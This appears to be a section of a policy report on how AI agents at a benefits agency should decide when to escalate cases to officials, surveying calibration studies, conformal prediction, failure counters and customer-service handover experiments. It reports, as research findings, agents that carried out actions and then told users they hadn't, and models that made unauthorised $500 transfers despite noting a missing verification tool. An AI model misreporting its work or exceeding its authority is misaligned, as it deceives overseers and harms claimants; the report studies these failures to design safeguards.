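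Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case with a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and had to either implement it or escalate the case to a person.

The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint to estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. A higher threshold means more escalation, although one sentence in the paper's introduction wrongly reverses this.

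| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. At the other end, GPT-5-mini tended to act on predictions that were only slightly more accurate than chance. GPT-5-nano comes from the same company and generation, but its threshold is 38 percentage points higher. An agency that replaced one with the other to save money could greatly change its escalation rate without changing any of its rules.

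The researchers also ran the tests without the hint and used how often each model escalated to work out its implied estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, because its errors cancelled out. Its estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

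Next, they told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also tried letting the models reason longer. The table gives the share of escalation decisions that were correct.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
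| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The combination worked best for both models. According to the introduction, stating the costs has no effect without extra reasoning, but that is roughly true only of Qwen. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences between them mean little.

Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98–100% of cases, even on the film task, which was left out of the training. Without the hint, it chose correctly in about 84% of cases. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48–68% of the time.

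Like the model without the hint, a benefits agency doesn't know in advance how likely its agent is to be right, for example that it reads 91% of similar payslips correctly. The training taught the model some arithmetic that ordinary code can do, but didn't solve the harder problem of finding that probability.

Another reason to leave the comparison to code is that a model may abstain often without following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An agency whose agent referred many cases might therefore conclude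 that the agent was following the threshold when it was only responding to the wording.

### Is the agent's own confidence any use?

These results don't cover the strongest current models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested no models from Anthropic or Google and only the smaller versions of GPT-5, while Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters. Tests of larger and newer models are more encouraging, though they mostly use quiz questions.

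An agent's stated confidence is useful if the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases it rates at 90% turn out right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them give a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

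Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong.

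The newest models are better at declining to guess on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model doesn't get right and measures the share that it answers wrongly, which is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Knowing more facts doesn't guarantee a low rate. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, or roughly two-thirds of those it doesn't get right. The benchmark tests what models remember from training, not whether they notice that a claimant's file lacks a document.

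Even an overconfident agent can be useful if its right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than its wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open geometry problems that it rated at least 50% likely to solve, then attempted 87 of them. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen problem it solved would have a higher score than a randomly chosen one it didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

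An agency can turn such scores into usable probabilities by checking them against past cases. If the agent was right in 88% of the cases it rated at about 97%, the software should treat a rating of 97% as 88%. The correction holds only for similar cases. When Moon worked out the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the corrected scores led to worse decisions at the 75% threshold than letting the models abstain.

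Even if an agent's confidence is well calibrated at each step, it doesn't show how often the agent will complete a whole case without an error. Suppose a renewal takes ten steps, and at each one the agent is 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. If its mistakes all fall in the same renewals, it completes 90% of renewals without an error. If they fall independently, it completes 35% without an error. If no two mistakes ever fall in the same renewal, every renewal contains one.

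*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar counterexample and also reports measurements of agents on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over the whole run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. It is therefore safer to calibrate on whole renewals, with officials checking whether the final result was right.

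### Running a case several times

The agency can also estimate uncertainty by running the same case ten times from the beginning and comparing the awards, without asking the agent how sure it is. If nine runs give £220 and one gives £170, the agreement is 90%. The runs have to use a test copy of the case, because each run on the live case could send the claimant a letter. Code should compare amounts and dates and ignore the explanations, whose wording will differ even when the result is the same.

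Disagreement between runs is a good reason to escalate, but agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right, because all ten runs use the same model and the same file and may misread a payslip in the same way. The agency should therefore look at past cases with 90% agreement and count how often officials confirmed the result, as it would with stated confidence.

### Training a separate checker

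A checker is a second program that estimates the probability that the agent is right in a new case. It learns from past cases, using details such as the type of document, the number of blank fields and how often repeated runs agree, together with an official's verdict on the agent's answer. The checker can learn to predict mistakes that the agent never reports, but it needs plenty of examples. If the agent gets 2% of renewals wrong, officials have to check about 25,000 to find 500 mistakes, and a new service won't have that many renewals.

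*LLM Performance Predictors* trains a checker of this type for content moderation. The checker's inputs include signals that distinguish missing evidence from a gap in the policy. This distinction would also help a benefits agency, because an agent can ask a claimant for a missing payslip but has to refer a gap in the rules to an official.

Some checkers read the numbers inside the model as it works. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), these numbers contain a better-calibrated signal of accuracy than the model's stated confidence. An agency can use such a checker only if it runs the model itself or its supplier provides access to these numbers, and many commercial services don't provide it.

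Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained internal checkers to detect questions that lack necessary information. Checkers trained on one set of maths problems had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another. They then used a checker to make models stop and ask a simulated user for clarification, but this didn't reliably improve the final results, mostly because the models made poor use of the answers. A checker would probably be more useful if it sent the case to an official, who could make better use of the missing information.

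### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns almost any of these scores into a list of plausible outcomes, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. A benefits agency could use it like this:

1. Officials decide a random sample of 999 past cases, so that the right outcome of each is known.
2. For every possible outcome in each case, the software calculates how badly it fits. This can be one minus the probability that the model or checker gives it.
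3. The software sorts the 999 cases by the score of the right outcome and takes the 950th lowest score as the cut-off.
4. In a new case, it keeps every outcome that scores at or below the cut-off.

If one outcome is left, the agent can go ahead. If there are several or none, the case goes to a person.

If the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the 999 old ones, the list will contain the right outcome at least 95% of the time. When the new case is ranked with the old ones, it is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of landing in the first 950. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces longer lists and therefore more escalations.

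The 95% covers all cases, including the escalated ones, so the agent can be wrong in more than 5% of the cases it decides alone. Suppose that the agent escalates 200 of 1,000 cases because their lists contain several outcomes, and that all 200 lists include the right one. The 50 failures that the guarantee allows could then all be among the 800 cases that the agent decides alone, an error rate of 6.25%.

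An average can also hide big differences between cases. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that the method may do better than promised on easy cases and worse on hard ones, and that no method can guarantee 95% for each case without strong assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a partial remedy, calibrating each class of outcome separately. An agency could do this for eligible and ineligible claimants if it had enough checked cases of both.

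The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one could swap places without changing the odds. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) gives an example where this may fail, which is calibrating on one year's exam and using the results on another's. A benefits agency might calibrate in autumn and find that the rates, the forms and the claimants' jobs have changed by April. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't require repeated runs of the same case to be independent. An agency can therefore use the agreement between those runs as its score.

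In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), researchers calibrated a model while it answered alone, then let it read unanimously wrong answers from other agents. The share of lists containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. Among certain low-confidence questions, it fell from 87% to 47%, while the average that a monitoring system would report stayed at 76%. An agency whose agents pass conclusions to one another should therefore calibrate them while they work together.

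### When a fact is missing

An agent can follow the right rule, calculate correctly and still be wrong because it lacks a fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that a missing fact is harder to detect than an ambiguous request, because the text of an ambiguous request contains both readings, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. The model can then silently assume a value for it.

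The most relevant evidence comes from unemployment insurance in Colorado. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used the state's official training materials to help write 250 questions. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts that an official would need before deciding. For example, a worker loses his job for using drugs at work, but the file has no information on one of the five legal requirements for disqualifying him from benefits.

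Four AI systems received the statutes and official guidance. On average, they recognised only 15% of the incomplete cases and decided the rest. The best, GPT 5.2, recognised 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 8%, and in 68% of the incomplete cases it declared the claimant ineligible, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact.

Telling the systems to hold back when facts were missing helped, but it also made some of them too cautious. GPT 5.2 went from recognising 30% of the incomplete cases to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Sampling several lines of reasoning and using the consensus made almost no difference, as you would expect if every line makes the same assumption. It recognised 58% of the incomplete cases, compared with 57% for a single line of reasoning.

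A checklist worked much better. One copy of the model lists the legal requirements from the guidance. A second marks each requirement as met, quoting the passage that proves it, or as unaddressed. A third reviews the marks and decides which gaps matter. If any do, the system gives no decision and lists the facts it needs. This method handled 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones correctly. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had recognised 8% of the incomplete cases by itself. Without the third copy, the method recognised only 70% of them.

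The checklist suits escalation well because it shows which fact is missing. An agent can ask the claimant for that fact and hand over the case if it doesn't get an answer. But the method still went ahead with about one in nine incomplete cases. The researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, and they acknowledge that real files are messier. An agency would need to test the method on its own files before using it.

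An agent that detects a gap in its information also needs to act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models declined to answer only 18.6–41.4% of questions with missing information, and that a model can notice the gap while reasoning and still give a definite answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that agents that research a topic and write a report most often didn't recognise that the request lacked key information. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and went on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that agents with incomplete instructions also tend to carry on, though a 32-billion-parameter model improved when it was rewarded for asking at the right time.

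*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that could change simulated records, send messages and move money. It used 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, while the other has a single change, such as a contradictory record, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

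The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%. The models averaged 67% when they lacked a tool the task required, but only 28% when the evidence conflicted. They were no more careful with tasks that changed records than with tasks that only involved writing a report. In 74% of the cases where a problem appeared during the work and the agent failed to stop, the agent had already seen the problem. In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents carried out the action and then told the user they hadn't.

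The tasks were artificial, and newer models may do better, but the results support keeping escalation rules outside the model. For example, code can block a decision if a required fact is missing.

### Cases unlike any the agency has tested

All the methods above estimate the chance of error from past cases, so they are little help with a case that has no close match among them. An agent can be 98% confident about such a case, but the agency cannot tell whether that figure is accurate. Code should therefore check whether a case is of a new type before comparing the agent's confidence with the threshold, and escalate it if so, whatever the confidence score.

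Unusual combinations of facts are the hardest kind of new case to define, because every case is unique if you include enough detail. With 12 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the claimant is self-employed, there are 4,096 possible combinations, and many will never have come up. There are only 66 pairs of facts, so an agency can start by counting how many checked cases contain each pair. If officials have checked 400 renewals from self-employed people and 300 from people with a partner abroad, but only two from self-employed people with a partner abroad, the agent should hand the next such case to a person.

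The cost threshold helps the agency decide how many checked cases are enough. If officials check 59 cases of one type and find no mistakes, the agency can be 95% confident that the agent gets at least 95% of them right. With 20 cases and no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Some types of case are too rare for the agency ever to reach 59, and officials can keep deciding those themselves.

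Counting works only for facts that the records contain. If a claimant explains in the chat that she is paid partly in free accommodation, the records may have no field for it. The agency can also use software to convert the whole file, including the messages, into numbers and measure how far it is from the nearest checked case. Sending the most distant 1% of renewals to a person would mean 200 cases a month. This measure works best alongside the count, because two files can look alike but differ in one word that matters, such as "not".

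To catch cases that no rule seems to fit, the agency can require the agent to cite the provision behind every conclusion. Code can then check each citation against a list of the provisions the agent may apply. If a citation is missing or not on the list, the case goes to a person. The agent may still cite a listed provision that has nothing to do with the case, so a checker or an official has to compare some of the citations with the facts.

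A change in the law is easier to detect because it comes with a date. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) cites a section of Vermont's unemployment statute that contains one wage test for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, and a different test for later years. An agent that retrieves the section could apply the old test by mistake. An agency can prevent this by storing start and end dates with each rule and having code select the rule for the relevant period. The agency should keep old rules, because a decision made in May could concern a payment for March.

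A change in the law also makes the agency's evidence of the agent's accuracy out of date. If officials checked 5,000 renewals under the old income rule, those checks don't show how well the agent applies the new one. Officials should decide the affected cases themselves, or confirm the agent's proposals, until they have checked enough cases under the new rule to recalibrate the agent.

The last kind of novelty is a request outside the agent's remit. A claimant renewing an award might also ask whether a new job would affect her visa, or ask for her former husband's address. A language model can produce a fluent answer to either. The agency should list the tasks the agent may do and send everything else to a person, because nobody can predict everything people might ask. It should also give the agent only the tools those tasks need. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised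 $500 transfers after writing that the tool for verifying them was missing.

Many messages will mix the two. If the claimant sends her payslip and asks about her visa in the same message, the agent may process the payslip and ignore the question. Software should split such a message into separate requests and keep the case open until each has an answer or a named person to deal with it.

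## How soon should a failing agent hand over?

Some failures are visible without any estimate of confidence. For example, an agent might ask for a payslip, fail to read the upload, ask again and receive the same unreadable file. It may keep asking unless something stops it, so the agency has to decide which failures to count and how many to allow before a person takes over.

### Which failures should count?

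Tool errors are the easiest to count. Developers of coding agents already count them, because an agent that fails to open a file will sometimes try the same file repeatedly. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes a short fingerprint of each call's tool name and inputs and compares it with the last 20 calls, which catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added this check because a limit on total steps was too coarse. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) allows more repetition. It reminds the agent after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures.

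Some models often get stuck. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its test runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that a scan of 6,549 agent projects found possible endless loops in 47. Most were possible because developers had not limited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents.

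Trying to open a missing file eight times does little harm, but repeating a payment might. If a tool times out while sending money, the payment may have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the claimant twice. Code should check the payment record before trying again, and hand the case to a person immediately if the record doesn't show whether the money was sent.

Fingerprints also miss an agent that changes one word of its search each time. The agency should therefore count steps without progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a lack of progress as a set number of steps in which the agent's state doesn't change. For a renewal, progress could mean a new fact, document or decision that it needs. The agent's own notes shouldn't count, or the agent could reset the counter by writing "still looking into this".

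Repeated questions and corrections are harder to detect because people rephrase them. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes an easy case, from a test of the US Social Security Administration's phone bot by AARP, the American organisation for older people. A caller asked how to estimate a benefit, and the bot recommended the agency's website in general terms. The caller repeated the question word for word and got a reply mostly about applying online. Code could catch that repetition by comparing the text, but the agency needs a second model to read the conversation and catch a rephrased question or a correction such as "no, that's my old address".

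An agency could start with limits like these, which are illustrative and would need testing on its own cases:

| Failure | What the software counts | Hand over at |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | Failed calls to the same tool for the same task | 3, or 1 if the call may have changed a record |
| Repeated question | Times the claimant asks again after an answer | 2 |
| Correction | Times the claimant says the agent has misunderstood | 2 |
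| No progress | Steps since the case last gained something it needs | 10 |
| Return | New contacts about the same problem, through any channel | 1 |

The software should also keep a total across all types of failure. The service has already failed a claimant three times if she has met one tool error, repeated one question and made one correction, even though she hasn't reached the separate limit for any of them.

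### Why the count must outlast the conversation

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, needed to give the Social Security Administration her new bank details. According to AARP, she called her local office and the national helpline repeatedly without reaching anyone, and requested a callback that she says never came. Then the website locked her out because it didn't recognise her middle initial. Her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually solved the problem. No AI agent caused these failures, but a count of failed attempts that covered only one phone call or one website visit would have missed most of them.

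A model can't keep the count reliably, because software often removes old messages from a long conversation before passing it to the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for a financial platform that keeps its counters in ordinary code. The model can ask clarifying questions, but the code counts them and determines when they must stop. The code also tracks requests for a person. The counters persist between messages even when the model no longer receives the early ones.

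A benefits agency would need to change two things in this design. Wu and colleagues don't show that the counters carry over to a customer's next session, so someone who closes the chat after two failures and returns the next morning might start again at zero. Their system also resets the counters when the topic changes, to stop details of one problem from affecting another. A claimant who asks about her payslip, then her address, then her payslip again would lose the count from her first payslip question.

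Giving each problem its own counter in the case record solves both difficulties if the phone line, the website and the local office all use it. If a caller hasn't proved who she is, the agent can ask whether she has contacted the agency about this before. The agent also shouldn't be able to clear the count by marking a problem as solved. A legal-aid lawyer told AARP that the Social Security bot disconnects some clients after treating their questions as answered. If someone calls back about the same problem within, say, 30 days, the old count should resume.

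Wu and colleagues didn't test where to set the limits. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the new system's sessions correct, compared with 79.0% of the older system's, in samples of 1,508 sessions each. But the two systems' customers came through different entry points, and the systems differed in many ways besides their counters.

### What happened when Alibaba's agent handed over

The best evidence on when to hand over comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a field experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Taobao randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some of their standard chats, while the other 345 handled all of theirs themselves. After 43% of all chats, the customer contacted Taobao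 again about the same problem within seven days, so a counter that covers only one chat would miss many repeat contacts in retail too.

Two programs monitored the agent's chats, one for requests beyond the agent's abilities and the other for frustration or doubts about the service. Either could pass a chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted. To measure the effects, the researchers paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers had handled from the start.

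| How the chat ended up | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
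| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper reports smaller increases in duration than the table does, such as 40.8% for frustrated customers, because it uses changes in the logarithm of duration as if they were percentages. The table converts those changes to actual percentage increases.

Technical handovers took longer, but quality was about the same as when a worker handled the whole chat. Handovers after detected frustration went much worse. They tended to come late in the chat, when the customer's mood had already worsened. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so much earlier and limited the damage, though ratings still fell by half a point.

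An example chat in the paper shows how frustration can develop. A customer paid 653 and got back only 598. The agent apologised, then sent a standard reply saying the refund had gone through without any issue. The customer had to ask where the rest of the money was before a worker found that Taobao still owed a service fee. The customer had corrected the agent in the second message, so a counter would have recorded a failure well before anyone sounded angry.

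Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into chats that seemed too late to save. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages when they took over a frustrated customer's chat, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and took the initiative in 44% of chats rather than 58%. Sending fewer messages may well have hurt, but a difference of about one in ten seems too small to explain much of the result.

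### How far the Alibaba results carry over

Taobao randomised the workers, so the estimates of the overall effects are fairly reliable. In standard chats, the agent reduced average duration by about 15% and ratings by 0.41, with no clear change in repeat contact. Ratings rose slightly, by 0.09, in chats that the same workers handled without the agent, perhaps because the workers could pay more attention to those chats.

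The comparisons between types of handover are weaker because nobody randomised when a person took over. The researchers matched chats on the issue, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, among other things. They couldn't match on what happened next. A chat counts as frustrated because it went badly, while the chat it was matched with only started in a similar way and may have gone smoothly. Some of the six-point rise in repeat contact might therefore have occurred even with an early handover. Workers also chose which chats to take over, and may have picked the ones they could fix.

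The ratings need particular caution. The 0.93 drop is based on only 446 chats across both groups. Ratings also fell by 0.86 when the agent finished alone, although those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. People seem to have disliked the agent even when it worked, so repeat contact is the better guide to whether a handover solved the problem.

This was also a 2024 system handling standard retail problems, with gig workers whom Taobao paid partly by the number of chats. A newer detector might notice frustration sooner. A benefits official might work harder on a difficult case, or might have a longer queue and less time for it. A benefits agency therefore shouldn't use the sizes of these effects in its calculations, but the effects are still a reason to count the agent's failures instead of waiting for people to get angry.

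Frustration is still useful as a backup trigger. If a claimant shows it after even one counted failure, the agent should hand over the case. Her message may also give a more accurate count of failures than the agency's own. If she writes "I've sent this form three times", software can check the record for the missing forms. But an agency that relies on frustration alone will serve angry people faster than people who stay polite through five failed uploads. Cases with signs of danger or despair should go through the separate distress routes, however few failures there have been.

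### When is another attempt worth the wait?

An agency can work out the limits in a failure counter rather than guess them. After each failure, it can compare the chance that another attempt will work with the harm of making the claimant wait for it.

Suppose the agency describes the agent's chance of solving a certain problem with a Beta(3,2) distribution. This treats the agent as if it had already succeeded three times and failed twice, so its estimated chance of success is 3/5, or 60%. Each new failure adds one to the number of attempts, so the estimate falls to 3/6 (50%) after one failure, 3/7 (43%) after two, and 3/8 (38%) after three.

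If handing over costs £15 and another attempt has a chance p of avoiding that cost, the attempt is worth making when

p × £15 > cost of the wait

Each failure makes the next attempt less promising, so it is enough to look one attempt ahead. The result depends heavily on the cost of waiting:

| Cost of one more attempt | Chance of success needed | When to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| £6 | 40% | After three failures |
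| £7 | 47% | After two failures |
| £8 | 53% | After one failure |
| £10 | 67% | Before the first attempt |

The limit on attempts should take into account the claimant's wait as well as the computing used, so the software should allow fewer attempts when the hardship trigger shows that time is short.

The calculation assumes that the software can detect when an attempt has failed, that a person will solve the problem, and that each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If a server is down, ten attempts in ten seconds are no more likely to succeed than one. A 5p retry would also pass the test hundreds of times in a row, so retries after tool errors need a fixed cap.

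*Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats the more general problem, in which an agent decides during its work whether to continue or transfer the task to a stronger model. The simplest version extends the paper's threshold for a finished task. If n steps remain and each costs c_s, the agent should hand over when

p < q − c_l / c_w + n × c_s / c_w

As before, q is the accuracy of whoever takes over, c_l is the cost of handing over and c_w is the cost of a wrong result. The more work that remains, the more readily the agent should hand it over. But this rule leaves out the value of waiting, since the next step may show that the agent is doing fine. The paper's full method works backwards from the last step to include that value.

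In its simulation of a 40-step task, the stronger model is right 90% of the time and handing over costs 15% as much as a wrong answer, or £45 if a wrong answer costs £300. When each step costs 60p, the full method hands over early only if the chance of success drops below a threshold between 2% and 8%, because gathering more evidence costs little. When each step costs £6, the threshold is about 100% for the first half of the task, so the agent should hand over immediately. At 60p a step, the simple rule handed over 68% of the tasks, with 93.4% right in the end, while the full method handed over 40%, with 96.0% right.

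The paper's only test on real models used 257 programming tasks and a single fixed threshold, so it didn't test the full method. Handing tasks from a weaker model to a stronger one midway reached about 75% accuracy while generating 30% less text than letting the weaker model finish and then choosing which answers to replace. The stronger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one failed. Officials will also be unable to resolve some cases, and unlike a model, they may be unavailable over a weekend. To reduce the delay, an agency can reserve a place in the officials' queue when the agent first fails, let the agent keep trying, and cancel the place if it solves the problem.

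Failures also reveal problems that the agent's own signals miss. When the simulation made 30% of the unsuccessful tasks look successful, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37% when it should have risen. A failed upload or a claimant's correction comes from outside the model, so it can still raise the failure count when the model's signals suggest success.

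### Requests for a person

An agency should treat a claimant's request for a person as a fixed trigger for handover. The agent's confidence is no reason to overrule her, as with the box on the German tax return. The agent can ask one question first, such as "I can tell you your payment date now. Do you still want to speak to someone?" If she says yes or doesn't answer, the agent should hand over the case.

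The system that Wu and colleagues describe is stricter, because a request alone doesn't lead to a handover. Code also checks the state of the conversation. That may suit a company that wants to settle simple questions quickly, but a benefits claimant can't switch to another provider if the code makes the wrong decision.

KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former Social Security employee, who asked on behalf of his son how to prevent overpayments that the agency might later reclaim. The bot kept giving general answers, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the bot, in his words, "glitched or whatever". Callers can say "agent" to try to get past the bot, but some of those who most need help may not think of that word. The system should therefore hand over when a caller asks for a person in any wording, presses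 a key or repeatedly stays silent.

The agency also has to define what counts as a handover. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a useful test for customer-service replies. A live transfer, a ticket that a specialist will handle, and a statement that a person will get in touch all count. Giving out a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't, because the customer then has to start again.

The strongest objection to a fixed trigger is that agencies may lack the staff to take the cases. The Social Security Administration shrank from about 57,000 workers to 51,400. According to Fox News, an audit found that its automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. If a quarter of those callers had asked for a person, staff would have had over 700,000 more calls a month. The agency added people to its phone lines in July 2025, but it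 took 1,000 of them from field offices, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a report from the left-leaning think tank CBPP.

Published waiting times can make the shortage look smaller than it is. The Social Security Administration's main telephone measure, average speed of answer, counts people who accept a callback as not waiting at all. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) puts that average at 13.3 minutes in June, while callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes. The agency's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* presents the audit as proof that its telephone figures were accurate, and they may have been.

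At ten minutes each, 1,000 requests a month would take the invented agency 167 hours. If 4,000 of its 20,000 claimants asked, it would need 667 hours, over three times the 200 hours estimated earlier for reviewing adverse decisions. An agency this overloaded may have to make people wait, but it can offer callbacks and serve urgent cases first. It shouldn't ignore the requests, because many of those people will call again, visit an office or, like the Taylors, turn to a politician.

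A better agent would reduce the number of requests for a person without blocking anyone. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) cites research in which speech-recognition failures made callers more likely to want a person and to complain. It also cites evidence that people avoid a bot when they expect it to transfer them later. If claimants know that they only have to ask once for a person, more of them may be willing to let the agent try.

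### When should the whole process stop?

When many cases fail for the same reason, the agency should fix the shared cause instead of escalating each case. Suppose the tax authority's data feed stops sending earnings from a large employer. If the agent hands over 400 renewals, reviewers spend ten minutes on each one finding the same gap. Other renewals may show no error and go through at the wrong amount. The agency needs to pause every renewal that depends on the feed and have somebody repair the feed.

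Software can spot this only if it records the cause of each failure as well as the count. Wu and colleagues describe a system that keeps a trace of every request, so staff can see whether a wrong answer came from a failed search, a faulty rule or the model's final choice. They use the traces to improve later versions, not to pause the live service, but the same records could be used for both.

With about 1,000 renewals per working day, the invented agency might normally see ten failures a day from one cause. If these occurred independently, 25 or more would happen by chance on only about one day in 20,000, so code could reasonably pause the process at 25. Real failures bunch together, for example when benefit rates change in April, so the agency should compare each count with counts from similar days. Some faults should trigger a stop the first time they happen. If the agent sends a claimant's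 new address to her violent former partner, code should immediately stop it from sending any more letters that contain addresses.

The agency should also count complaints across cases. When HMRC suspended child benefit based on travel data, weekly calls rose more than twentyfold before it stopped opening new enquiries. Some of the increase came from the growing number of enquiries, so calls per suspension is the useful measure. If HMRC had set a limit on that ratio in advance, it might have paused much earlier.

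A pause should cover only the cases the fault could affect. If only one employer's data are missing, the agent can keep renewing awards for everyone else, and the affected claimants should keep receiving their old payments while they wait. The pause can start automatically, but a named official should decide when to end it. Before ending it, the official should test the repair and send every case the agent completed since the fault began back for review.

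## How can an agency avoid escalating almost everything?

An agency could adopt ten triggers for escalation: refusals, discretion, conflicting records, missing facts, low confidence, unfamiliar cases, distress, hardship, repeated failures and requests for a person. Each can seem to add little work by itself, but together they may send reviewers far more cases than they can read.

### How small error rates add up

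Suppose each of the ten triggers fires needlessly on 5% of the invented agency's renewals, independently of the others. The chance that a renewal sets off none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40%, about 8,000 of the 20,000 monthly renewals, would go to a person.

If the reviewers have 1,200 hours a month for 8,000 cases, they can give each case nine minutes. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, they can finish 3,600 cases, or 18% of all renewals. The other 4,400 wait, and another 8,000 arrive the next month. After six months, the queue holds 26,400 cases, more than seven months' work.

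The agency also needs time for the 1,000 renewals a month that a person should decide, which leaves time for 2,600 needless escalations. Each of the ten triggers could therefore fire needlessly on only about 1.5% of the remaining renewals. A 5% error rate is more than three times that limit.

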